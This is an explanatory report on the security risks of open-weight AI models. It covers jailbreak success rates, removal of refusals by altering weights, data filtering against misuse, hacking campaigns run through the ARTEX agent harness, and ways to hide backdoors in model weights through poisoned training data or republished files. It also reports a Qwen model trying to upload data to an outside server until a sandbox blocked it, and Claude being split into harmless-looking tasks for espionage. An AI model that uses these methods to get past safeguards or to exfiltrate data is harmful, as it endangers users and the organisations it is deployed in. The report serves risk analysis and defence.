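The weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. If Moonshot deleted Kimi K3 from its download page, everyone who already had it could keep running it and pass it on. UK AISI therefore describes the risk of misuse from a dangerous open-weight model as persistent and irreversible.

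Developers cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If researchers find a prompt that defeats a closed model's refusals, the provider can change the model or its filters so that the prompt stops working for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version, but the people it most wants to stop have no reason to install it. They can keep using the old version, whose refusals would have to withstand every technique invented after its release.

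Businesses value this permanence. UK AISI lists it as a benefit of open weights, because a provider can't alter or retire a model that a company has built its product on. The same permanence means that a developer can't recall the model from criminals.

### How well refusals hold against prompts

The safeguards on early Chinese open-weight models often failed even against people who only typed prompts. In early 2025, Cisco used an automatic jailbreaking program to send DeepSeek's model 50 harmful requests, and all 50 succeeded, SecurityWeek reported. Later that year, CAISI tested DeepSeek models with a common jailbreak. The most secure of them, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models, according to NIST.

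GLM-5.2 was much better at refusing malicious requests in July 2026. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. The requests differed from those in the DeepSeek tests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but Z.ai had clearly trained its model to refuse.

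The same model worked on all ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI gave it, each allowing up to 300 messages, and never refused to write an exploit. A security engineer might ask for an exploit for a known browser flaw as part of ordinary work, so a model that refused all such requests would be useless to defenders. Refusal training can catch people who state a criminal purpose, but attackers can leave that out of their requests.

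Other models' safeguards also did little to block attack tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused some of UK AISI's narrow tasks, mainly ones that involved working out what a compiled program does, but this barely slowed the testers. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, and Pogorelec notes that this was the version Z.ai had officially released, with its refusals intact.

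In Anthropic's tests, the released version of GLM-5.3 refused direct requests for harmful help about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic then tried three ways around the refusals. Two left the weights unchanged, and the model engaged with harmful hacking requests 64 percent of the time with one and 92 percent with the other. The third altered the weights, and the model engaged every time. Fasano and colleagues summarise these results as a success rate of "between 64% and 100%". ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* warns against reading them as a single test in which the safeguards failed completely, since each figure comes from a different condition.

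### What it costs to remove them

CAISI points out in its GLM-5.2 report that testing an open-weight model with prompts shows only the minimum a determined user can get out of it. Someone with the weights can change the model itself.

Refusals are vulnerable to this because the training that produces them comes late and changes the model little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which late training mostly put a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and left them in place. Removing the wrapper makes them accessible again. Kumari reports that Anthropic published an example in which its altered version of GLM-5.3 recognised the risks of a harmful instruction but followed it anyway.

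Altering GLM-5.3 took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of processor time, at roughly $2 an hour. The altered model refused about 3, 2 and 12 percent of the requests in three standard sets of harmful requests, while the original had refused more than 90 percent in the first two. The altered model did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and lost only a few percent on some hacking tests, according to ITmedia. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* reports that the people who altered the model had no previous experience with the method. They were professional AI researchers, however, and a typical criminal is not.

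The $4,400 is best read as the cost to the first person who removes the safeguards. Several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, and anyone who uses one pays only for the download and the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware found Anthropic's result unsurprising because altered copies of open-weight models were already common, and people often make them for legitimate security testing. That is a fair criticism of the result's novelty, but the fact that such copies are common makes the safeguards look even weaker.

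### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive retraining. One family of methods, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up, so that it can't give a useful answer.

These methods work reasonably well against prompts but have been disappointing against retraining. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing defences typically fail after a few dozen to several hundred training steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. In their own experiments, circuit breaking also failed quickly when they retrained the model on harmless encyclopedia text. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove such a defence unintentionally.

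*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems and notes that there is little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A more promising approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. To test this with biology, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got all the text. For others, the researchers first removed documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and in one version of the filter a small language model then judged some of those. The strictest version skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, or 8 to 9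 percent of all documents. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and did just as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as earlier defences had withstood.

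The researchers acknowledge that this is still a modest barrier in absolute terms. Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They think collecting good training text would be harder for an attacker, since the research dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make. The models were tiny by current standards, with about a hundredth as many weights as GLM-5.3. The tests measured knowledge through multiple-choice and similar questions, which is far from measuring the ability to make a weapon.

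Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in documents it is given. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could answer correctly. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents used together.

Removing only some of the biology data from a model's training may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in this way. After similar retraining to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology.

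### Why hacking is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus mutates. It seems to work much less well for general tendencies. For instance, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were not consistently harder to turn toxic.

A developer could leave some narrow hacking knowledge, such as collections of finished exploits, out of the training data, but most hacking skill comes from ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read code, work out what the program does with unexpected input, run it, study the crash and try again. Fixing bugs takes the same skills, so removing everything that teaches them would ruin the model as a coding assistant, which is what most customers are paying for.

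GLM-5.3 is a good example of how hard it is to separate coding ability from hacking ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai wanted a better coding agent that could also find security flaws, but the model became much better at turning flaws into exploits than the company had intended. Z.ai could have skipped training the model to find flaws, which would probably have made it a weaker hacker, but it is hard to say how much weaker because Z.ai improved its coding and hacking in the same round of training.

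OpenAI found that when gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, the cause was usually general, such as managing its time badly, mishandling a tool or giving up too early on a good idea. As models get better at long tasks of any kind, they also make fewer of these mistakes when hacking.

The weakness with supplied documents is also worse for hacking than for biology. An attacker targeting open-source software can give the model much of the information it needs by supplying the whole program, and often the patch that shows where the flaw was.

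### Testing what a hostile user could make of the model

Developers can't control what people do with a model after releasing its weights, but they can try to find out beforehand what an attacker could do with it. They used to report mainly how often a new open-weight model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that this tests the wrong version of the model, because a serious attacker will modify it first. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they modified the model themselves as an attacker might.

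The researchers imagined someone with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first reduced the model's refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Then they trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The hacking training used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are puzzles where the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

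The training helped noticeably in biology, but the trained model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model on most of the company's own tests. It barely helped in hacking, where scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Removing the refusals made no difference to hacking because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. The researchers also estimated that an attacker who kept trying would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. That might be practical against a copy of a program on the attacker's own machine, but so many failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

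These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They are strong evidence about gpt-oss in August 2025, but they have some gaps. The training data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools around the model were simple. The researchers didn't give rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so they may have underestimated what those models could do. OpenAI also ran the test on its own product, although an outside group, SecureBio, helped with some of the biology.

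The results provide little evidence about newer models, since GLM-5.3 can already write complete browser exploits without any hostile training. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little to what is already available. A developer that compares its model only with the last open-weight release would miss this cumulative increase.

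### Holding back the weights

Z.ai's main precaution with GLM-5.3 was its two-week delay in publishing the weights, during which vetted security partners evaluated the model.

Delaying a release can give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an unrestricted copy, but it does not make refusals more durable. On launch day Z.ai opened a site that listed more than 2,400 security flaws found by its GLM models, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, Axios reported. But two weeks is a short time. The defenders who had early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and they had about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the patch and everyone affected has to install it.

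The delay also did not cover the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had released Flash's weights while the main model's were still pending, and that Flash later built a working exploit in Anthropic's tests.

By the end of September, Anthropic had defeated Z.ai's safeguards in all three ways it tried, despite any extra work Z.ai had done on them in those two weeks.

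### Closed models get jailbroken too

Defenders of open weights point out that the safeguards on closed models also fail. In Cisco's test, the jailbreaking program succeeded 26 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1, and between 36 and 96 percent against the other models apart from DeepSeek's. CAISI's figure was lower, but American models still responded to 8 percent of malicious requests. When Wallace and colleagues ran their hacking tests on the version of o3 that OpenAI sold to the public, it refused only 0.7 percent of the time, so a closed model in 2025 could refuse practice hacking tasks about as rarely as an open one.

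The closed providers OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their models that are best at writing exploits. Anthropic says the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 all failed against Claude with its safeguards on. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and only against those techniques. One of them involved altering the weights, which outsiders can't attempt on Claude because its weights aren't public.

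The larger difference is in what happens after a jailbreak succeeds. The provider of a hosted model may notice it in the traffic, block the technique for all users, close the account and, if the problem is bad enough, withdraw the model. Failed attempts also help the provider spot misuse, because a user who sends twelve malicious requests to get one answer leaves a record of eleven failures on its servers. A careful attacker may still go unnoticed, and a banned one may open another account. But the provider gets repeated chances to catch the attacker, which the developer of an open-weight model gives up when it publishes the weights.

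Capable open-weight models also make bans on closed services less effective. An attacker whom Anthropic cuts off mid-attack can continue with GLM-5.3, which is about four months behind Anthropic's models in hacking ability.

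## Have open-weight models been used in real attacks?

Yes, investigators have described at least four hacking campaigns in which the attackers relied mainly on models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. The best known is a series of break-ins at South Korean financial firms in September and October 2026. But it is unclear whether open weights made these attacks possible, because the attackers may have used DeepSeek through an ordinary online service.

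### The break-ins in South Korea

The first break-ins came to light on September 30, 2026, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). By October 5, seven firms had reported leaks: three of the country's largest banks (Hana, KB Kookmin and Shinhan), Busan Bank, the savings banks Welcome and Yegaram, and the lender Hyundai Capital. Park's *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) put the number of people affected at more than 67,000, and Smalley reported at least 68,000 a day later. Nearly all of them were customers of Yegaram, which reported about 40,000, or Shinhan, which reported about 25,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026).

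The stolen data included names, contact details, incomes, loan limits and resident registration numbers (South Korea's national identity numbers). The head of the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, saw no sign that the thieves could use any of it directly to make payments. But a caller could use the income and loan details to pose quite convincingly as a victim's bank.

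Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana had together spent almost 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security the year before. The attacks went around the banks' core networks and probed less protected systems meant for employees, outside contractors and loan agents. One was a service where loan brokers check the progress of applications, and another supported bank employees' work on mobile devices. The attacker also seems to have tried usernames and passwords that others had stolen in earlier leaks. In Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University compares this to coming in through a window and thinks it explains why the damage stayed fairly small. By comparison, a 2025 breach at the retailer Coupang affected 33 million people.

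The official toll kept rising through October:

| Date of report | Financial firms | Scale of the leaks |
|---|---|---|
| October 5 | 7 | more than 67,000 people |
| October 14 | 16 | about 100,000 records |
| October 28 | 20 | – |
| November 5 | 37 | more than 470,000 records |

The mid-October figures come from Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). The last row comes from The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026), which also reports that thieves stole about 1 billion won ($745,000) and that the leaked records contained no names or identity numbers that could enable illegal transactions. Shinhan had already said that its leak included names, so the regulator may have meant only that thieves could not use the data to move money.

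The later totals cover every leak since September 30, so they don't show how many firms a single attacker hit. Some of the increase comes from firms revising their own figures. KB Kookmin raised its count from 119 people to 2,210, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026). On October 21, regulators detected more than 4.4 million attempts to scan financial systems, mostly from internet addresses classified as North Korean. An official at the Financial Security Institute warned that attackers can fake or reroute such addresses. The evidence about which AI models the attacker used covers only the break-ins of late September and early October.

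### ARTEX and the models behind it

Investigators found traces of a program called ARTEX on a server linked to the attacks. A Chinese security engineer had published it in the summer of 2026 for penetration testing, or attacking a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX is a harness that gives a language model the tools to run commands, keeps a shared record of what the model discovers, and divides a break-in into tasks for several agents, as iTnews explains in *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

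ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so its user has to connect it to one. Its documentation covers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. News reports often call ARTEX a "Chinese AI tool", which makes it easy to confuse with Chinese AI models. Finding ARTEX on a server doesn't show which model the attacker used or whether the attacker was in China.

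The security company CrowdStrike published the missing details on October 7. It traced the attacks to one internet address, where the attacker had left a folder publicly readable. A document in that folder led to a second server, in Hong Kong, where more open folders contained ARTEX settings and records of the attacker's conversations with AI models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from the American company xAI, in Claude Code sessions.

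Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally runs Anthropic's Claude models, but people can connect it to others, as this attacker did. Some of the coverage therefore leaves it unclear which model the attacker was using. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that the attacker asked Claude where hackers usually sell stolen Korean data. The answer may have come from a Claude model, or from GLM or Grok running inside Claude Code.

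DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is not an especially strong hacking model. It had achieved no full hijacks in Anthropic's test of attacks on compiled programs. The Korean attacker still used it to get into several banks, probably because trying old passwords on a poorly protected broker system takes less skill than attacking a browser. Tests of exploit-writing are therefore a poor guide to the harm weaker models can do to badly defended targets.

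### Who the attacker was

CrowdStrike has not linked the break-ins to any known group. It assesses with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese, because they used ARTEX and Chinese-language prompts, and that they wanted money, because they looked for places to sell the data.

In one Claude Code session, the attacker asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied at South China University of Technology and lived in Maoming, a city in Guangdong. CrowdStrike thinks the details probably belong to the attacker. But the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make this person 19, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. The résumé may also be made up, since a hacker has more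 reason than most people to invent one.

In early October, South Korean police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group. They had identified 28 internet addresses, most of which the attacker had used to hide the attack's real source.

### What did open weights contribute?

How much the open weights mattered in this attack depends on where the DeepSeek model was running, which Infosecurity Magazine's account leaves out. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, the public weights contributed almost nothing, since DeepSeek could sell the same service without publishing them. If another company hosted the model, it could do so because the weights were public. Either company could have cut the attacker off, but nobody could have if the attacker self-hosted the model.

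Cost makes a hosted service more likely. In a different ARTEX campaign, CrowdStrike found that the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion. At the average cost per token in UK AISI's tests on its simulated company network, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because prices depend on the kinds of tokens a task uses. Still, an attacker who can use a hosted model for $17 has little financial reason to rent data-centre hardware to run it, though one who worries about being watched might do so anyway.

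The low price probably helped the attacker more than the open weights did. Open weights can lower prices because any company can host the model and compete, but a closed model could be cheap too. There is no sign that the attacker altered a model to remove its refusals. That may not have been necessary, since GLM-5.3, as released by Z.ai, had refused none of Irregular's attack tasks.

A closed model almost certainly could have carried out the same attacks. ARTEX works with closed models, and closed models were ahead of DeepSeek's at hacking. Smalley notes that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. No criminal was directing those agents, but the break-in shows that closed models can get into real systems. It is less clear whether a closed model's provider would have noticed the attacker in time. Anthropic had faced that situation a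 year earlier.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code to automate much of an espionage campaign. It called the group GTG-1002 and had high confidence that the Chinese state was behind it. According to AI Shield Daily (2026), the hackers got past Claude's refusals by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked harmless individually and by posing as security professionals doing legitimate work. Claude carried out each task without information about the purpose of the whole operation.

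Claude's trained refusals therefore failed, much as an open-weight model's would have. But because the requests passed through Anthropic's servers, its staff were able to notice the pattern in mid-September. Anthropic said the hackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Over about ten days it banned the accounts it identified, and it notified affected organisations.

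The provider of a closed model stopped a campaign, but only after some break-ins had succeeded, and the hackers kept what they had stolen.

### Four more cases

In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io found an open folder on a server in Hong Kong with more than 2,400 files from an active hacking campaign. According to its report, *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro planned the attacks and wrote scripts, while Claude Code ran the commands. The attackers broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and into two companies in Taiwan. In the United States, they got no further than scanning and preparing fake copies of two local government websites. In a setup like this, the prompts go to whoever runs the DeepSeek model, so Anthropic can monitor much less even though the attackers are using its software.

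Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered another attacker's session logs. The attacker used DeepSeek with a harness called Hermes Agent, which looked for weaknesses, downloaded published exploits, and tried them on targets. The attacker used Claude Code only to test connections. Unit 42 thinks this person was still trying out different AI products.

The largest of these campaigns began on October 17, 2026. A Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecom providers, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, with help from a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside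 nine of the organisations, so most of the 200 may have kept the group out. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important moments. For one Greek government body, that person supplied login credentials from 2022 that still worked. CrowdStrike's threat hunters spotted the campaign, and the attackers sometimes left files on their control server exposed, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

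Only one of the cases involves evidence of self-hosting. Genians, a South Korean security company, found several signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky had "used and experimented with" local language models. Local models run on the user's own machines and are almost always open-weight. It is unclear how much they helped Kimsuky. The same group had used ChatGPT in 2025 to forge a South Korean military identity card for a phishing email, as Lee reports in *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake military ID*. Genians, not OpenAI, made that discovery too, though OpenAI had banned other suspected North Korean accounts that February.

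| Campaign | Main model | How outsiders learned of it | Who could have cut off the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic saw it on its own service | Anthropic, which did |
| Hong Kong servers, June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hunt.io found an open folder | Unclear |
| Hermes Agent user | DeepSeek | Unit 42 recovered session logs | Unclear |
| South Korean firms, autumn 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Firms reported leaks; CrowdStrike found open folders | Unclear |
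| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | DeepSeek | CrowdStrike's threat hunters; exposed server | Unclear |
| Kimsuky's local models | Not named | Genians studied the group's attacks | Nobody |

"Unclear" appears so often because an investigator can find a model's name in a log without knowing who was running the model. If the attacker was using DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have ended that access, as Anthropic did, but there is no sign in these cases that it did so.

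### The breaches of American agencies

On December 4, 2026, The New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX to break into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. China denied it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The CIA system was unclassified and used for analysing publicly available information, and the FBI system was the National Crime Information Center. Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) reports that officials had become more confident that China was responsible, but that it was still unclear how serious the breaches were.

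These breaches are likely to influence the debate in Washington more than any others, but they provide little evidence about open-weight models. Officials have pointed to ARTEX, which can run equally well on a closed model, and it is unclear from the reports which model it used. An FBI alert of November 13 had warned about ARTEX in general but, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, did not publicly connect it to the breaches of US agencies.

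ARTEX has proved as hard to withdraw as published weights. Its developer removed the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies and modified versions still circulate, along with a commercial edition. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and the FBI thought the real number was higher. Some of those panels may belong to people doing legitimate testing.

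### How much of this anyone can see

Counting public cases would give a badly biased picture of whether hackers prefer open or closed models, because misuse of open models comes to light in different ways from misuse of closed ones.

A closed provider can search its own records for misuse, and several providers publish what they find. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported on how hackers used AI in the last quarter of 2025 and said it wanted to use such findings to strengthen its own models. When attackers host a model themselves, only they have the records, so the public learns of an attack if they make a mistake or an investigator obtains their files.

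Suppose hackers carried out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with self-hosted ones. If providers and investigators exposed 20 of the closed-model attacks but only 2 of the self-hosted ones, a count of public cases would make closed models look ten times as popular with hackers. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates.

The victim usually can't tell which model the attackers used. Kaspersky, another security company, studied a campaign against schools and universities in which the language model ran on the attackers' server and the malware on the victim's computer only carried out the commands it received, Help Net Security reports. The victim's records would contain those commands, but not the name of the model that wrote them. Speed can suggest that an AI was involved. Google's investigators saw ARTEX generate 27 events in 23 seconds, according to iTnews, but open-weight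 and closed models can both work that fast.

The known DeepSeek cases also overrepresent careless attackers. The South Korean attacker, the group Hunt.io found, and part of Vapor Panda's operation all came to light through open folders or exposed servers. Constantin quotes Joe Lin, who runs the offensive hacking company Twenty, as saying that ARTEX users gain speed but lose stealth and depth. A patient group that self-hosts a model and secures its server properly could do far more damage without appearing in reports like these.

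Other biases skew the evidence in different directions. Closed providers also report minor misuse, such as the fraudulent résumés that led OpenAI to ban North Korean accounts, so their tallies can overstate the harm. Security companies sell protection and benefit when AI attacks get attention. The attackers in at least three of the four DeepSeek campaigns wrote in Chinese, so they may have picked DeepSeek because it was cheap and familiar. Hackers elsewhere may choose other models.

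## How can a backdoor be hidden in a model's weights?

A backdoor gets into a model's weights through training. Somebody trains the model on examples in which a trigger leads to harmful behaviour, and the weights change until the model learns to respond to the trigger in that way. Researchers have done this cheaply in many models. It is less certain whether a backdoor would still work after a company retrains the model for its own purposes, and the answer depends a lot on who planted it.

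### What a backdoor has to do

A backdoor has to work when its trigger is present and stay hidden when it is absent. Researchers measure the two requirements separately:

- The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker chose.
- The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it does the same thing.

An attacker wants the model to misbehave often when the backdoor's trigger is present and almost never otherwise, because users would soon notice a model that leaked passwords at random. A model that writes insecure code for everybody, equally often with or without the trigger, is bad but has no backdoor.

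A trigger can be a string of odd characters, which is easy to train, but the attacker has to put it somewhere the model will read it, such as a web page. It can also be ordinary text, such as a company's name in a file path, which the company's own computers supply without any further work by the attacker. Or it can be a general situation that the model recognises from many small cues. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* explains that such triggers are harder to train, because the model may learn the wrong cue, but they leave no specific word to search for.

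### Why nobody can find it by reading the file

A backdoor in ordinary software consists of instructions, such as a line in a login program that accepts a secret password for any account. Specialists can often work out what a program does even without its source code.

In a backdoored model, the rule "if the trigger appears, do this" exists only as slight changes to numbers that also help the model do everything else, not as a line of code that someone could read. A single weight means nothing by itself, because its effect depends on the numbers the software multiplies it by, which depend on the user's text and all the earlier layers. Someone with a clean copy of the model can compare the two files and see which weights differ, but not what the differences do. If the maker planted the backdoor before release, there may be no clean copy. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of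 the AI Supply Chain* (2026) concludes that models are far harder to inspect or verify than traditional software, even when their weights are public.

### What a backdoored model can do on a company's own machines

Lucas Atkins, chief technology officer of the American AI company Arcee, argues that when a company runs a Chinese model in its own data centre, the model's developer can't access the model or the users' data, El Balad reports. That is true of a model on its own, which can't send anything back to its developer, but a backdoor could still make it give bad advice or write flawed programs.

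A model running in an agent can write a command that sends a file to a stranger's server, and the harness will carry it out. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The researchers planted a backdoor using a public dataset and a rented processor, then ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. When the trigger appeared, the model handed over the project's credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. Codex CLI worked as designed, and the backdoor used the access to files and commands that the tool gave the model.

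A model can also try to send data out without anyone planning it. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that in a test by the Canadian developer Cohere, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a test string to a server in Beijing, but a sandbox blocked it. The article says outside researchers thought the attempt was probably a side effect of training.

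### Who could plant one

| Who plants it | What they control | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| The model's maker | The data, the training and the published file | Discovery would ruin the maker's business |
| An outsider who poisons the data | A few of the documents that the maker collects | They can't choose or test anything else |
| Someone who alters and republishes the file | The finished weights | People have to download the altered copy |

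The maker can hide a backdoor most easily, since it can keep training until the backdoor works and test it before release. An outsider can only publish text online and hope that the maker collects it for training. A republisher starts with a finished model and needs far less computing power than the maker did. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA warn companies about this danger in a joint paper and advise them to check a cryptographic signature showing that the file matches the one originally published. That check can reveal a republisher's changes but not a backdoor added by the maker, who would sign the backdoored file.

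Only republishing depends on open weights, because developers of closed models don't give customers the weights. Poisoned data can affect both open and closed models, whether American or Chinese, so a backdoor in a Chinese model would not prove that the company or the Chinese government had put it there.

### How much poisoned text is enough

Researchers used to assume that an outsider would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained larger models on more data, as is usual. To make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared,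 they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some normal text, the trigger and then gibberish.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, which an outsider could easily write, and made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

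However, a backdoor that makes a model print gibberish is a nuisance but not much use to a spy. Anthropic's summary limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The models had been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a far more dangerous behaviour. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned 0.1 percent of the text. In their best method, ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, mentioned the link between the trigger and a command as if it were routine. The command downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker can change what the backdoor does by replacing that program.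 The researchers then trained each model to act as a command-line agent, using only clean data.

They gave each finished agent 32 tries at every test request and counted a success if it produced the command at least once:

| Model size (weights) | Trigger: a company's name in a file path | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

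The developer's own post-training on clean data helped the attacker by teaching the models the format in which an agent receives requests. The backdoor rarely worked right after pretraining, before the models had learned this format. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability.

An outsider would struggle to plant this much text. The 0.1 percent share came to about 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much as in the earlier experiment. But when Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005 percent, the largest model still produced the command some of the time. That smaller share was about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

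### Altering a finished model

Planting a backdoor in a finished model is even easier. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, needed only ten training examples to get an open-weight model to write code that would let attackers run their own commands on the machine running it. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, this took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. AISLE planted the same backdoor in five models, with one small round of training each, and got the same outcome in every model it checked.

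A republisher can also add a backdoor while leaving almost the whole file unchanged. Some newer models keep part of what they have learned in a large lookup table. As the model processes text, it fetches the values stored for short runs of tokens and mixes them into its calculation, and a "gate" controls how much gets through. In *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu confined a backdoor to this memory system in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, changing 32.8 million of the model's 176 billion weights, or 0.019 percent. When a prompt contained a meaningless trigger string, the model answered harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

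They compared the original and altered models on two standard sets of harmful requests, training a separate altered model for each set. The figures show how often the model gave a harmful answer:

| Condition | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
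| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

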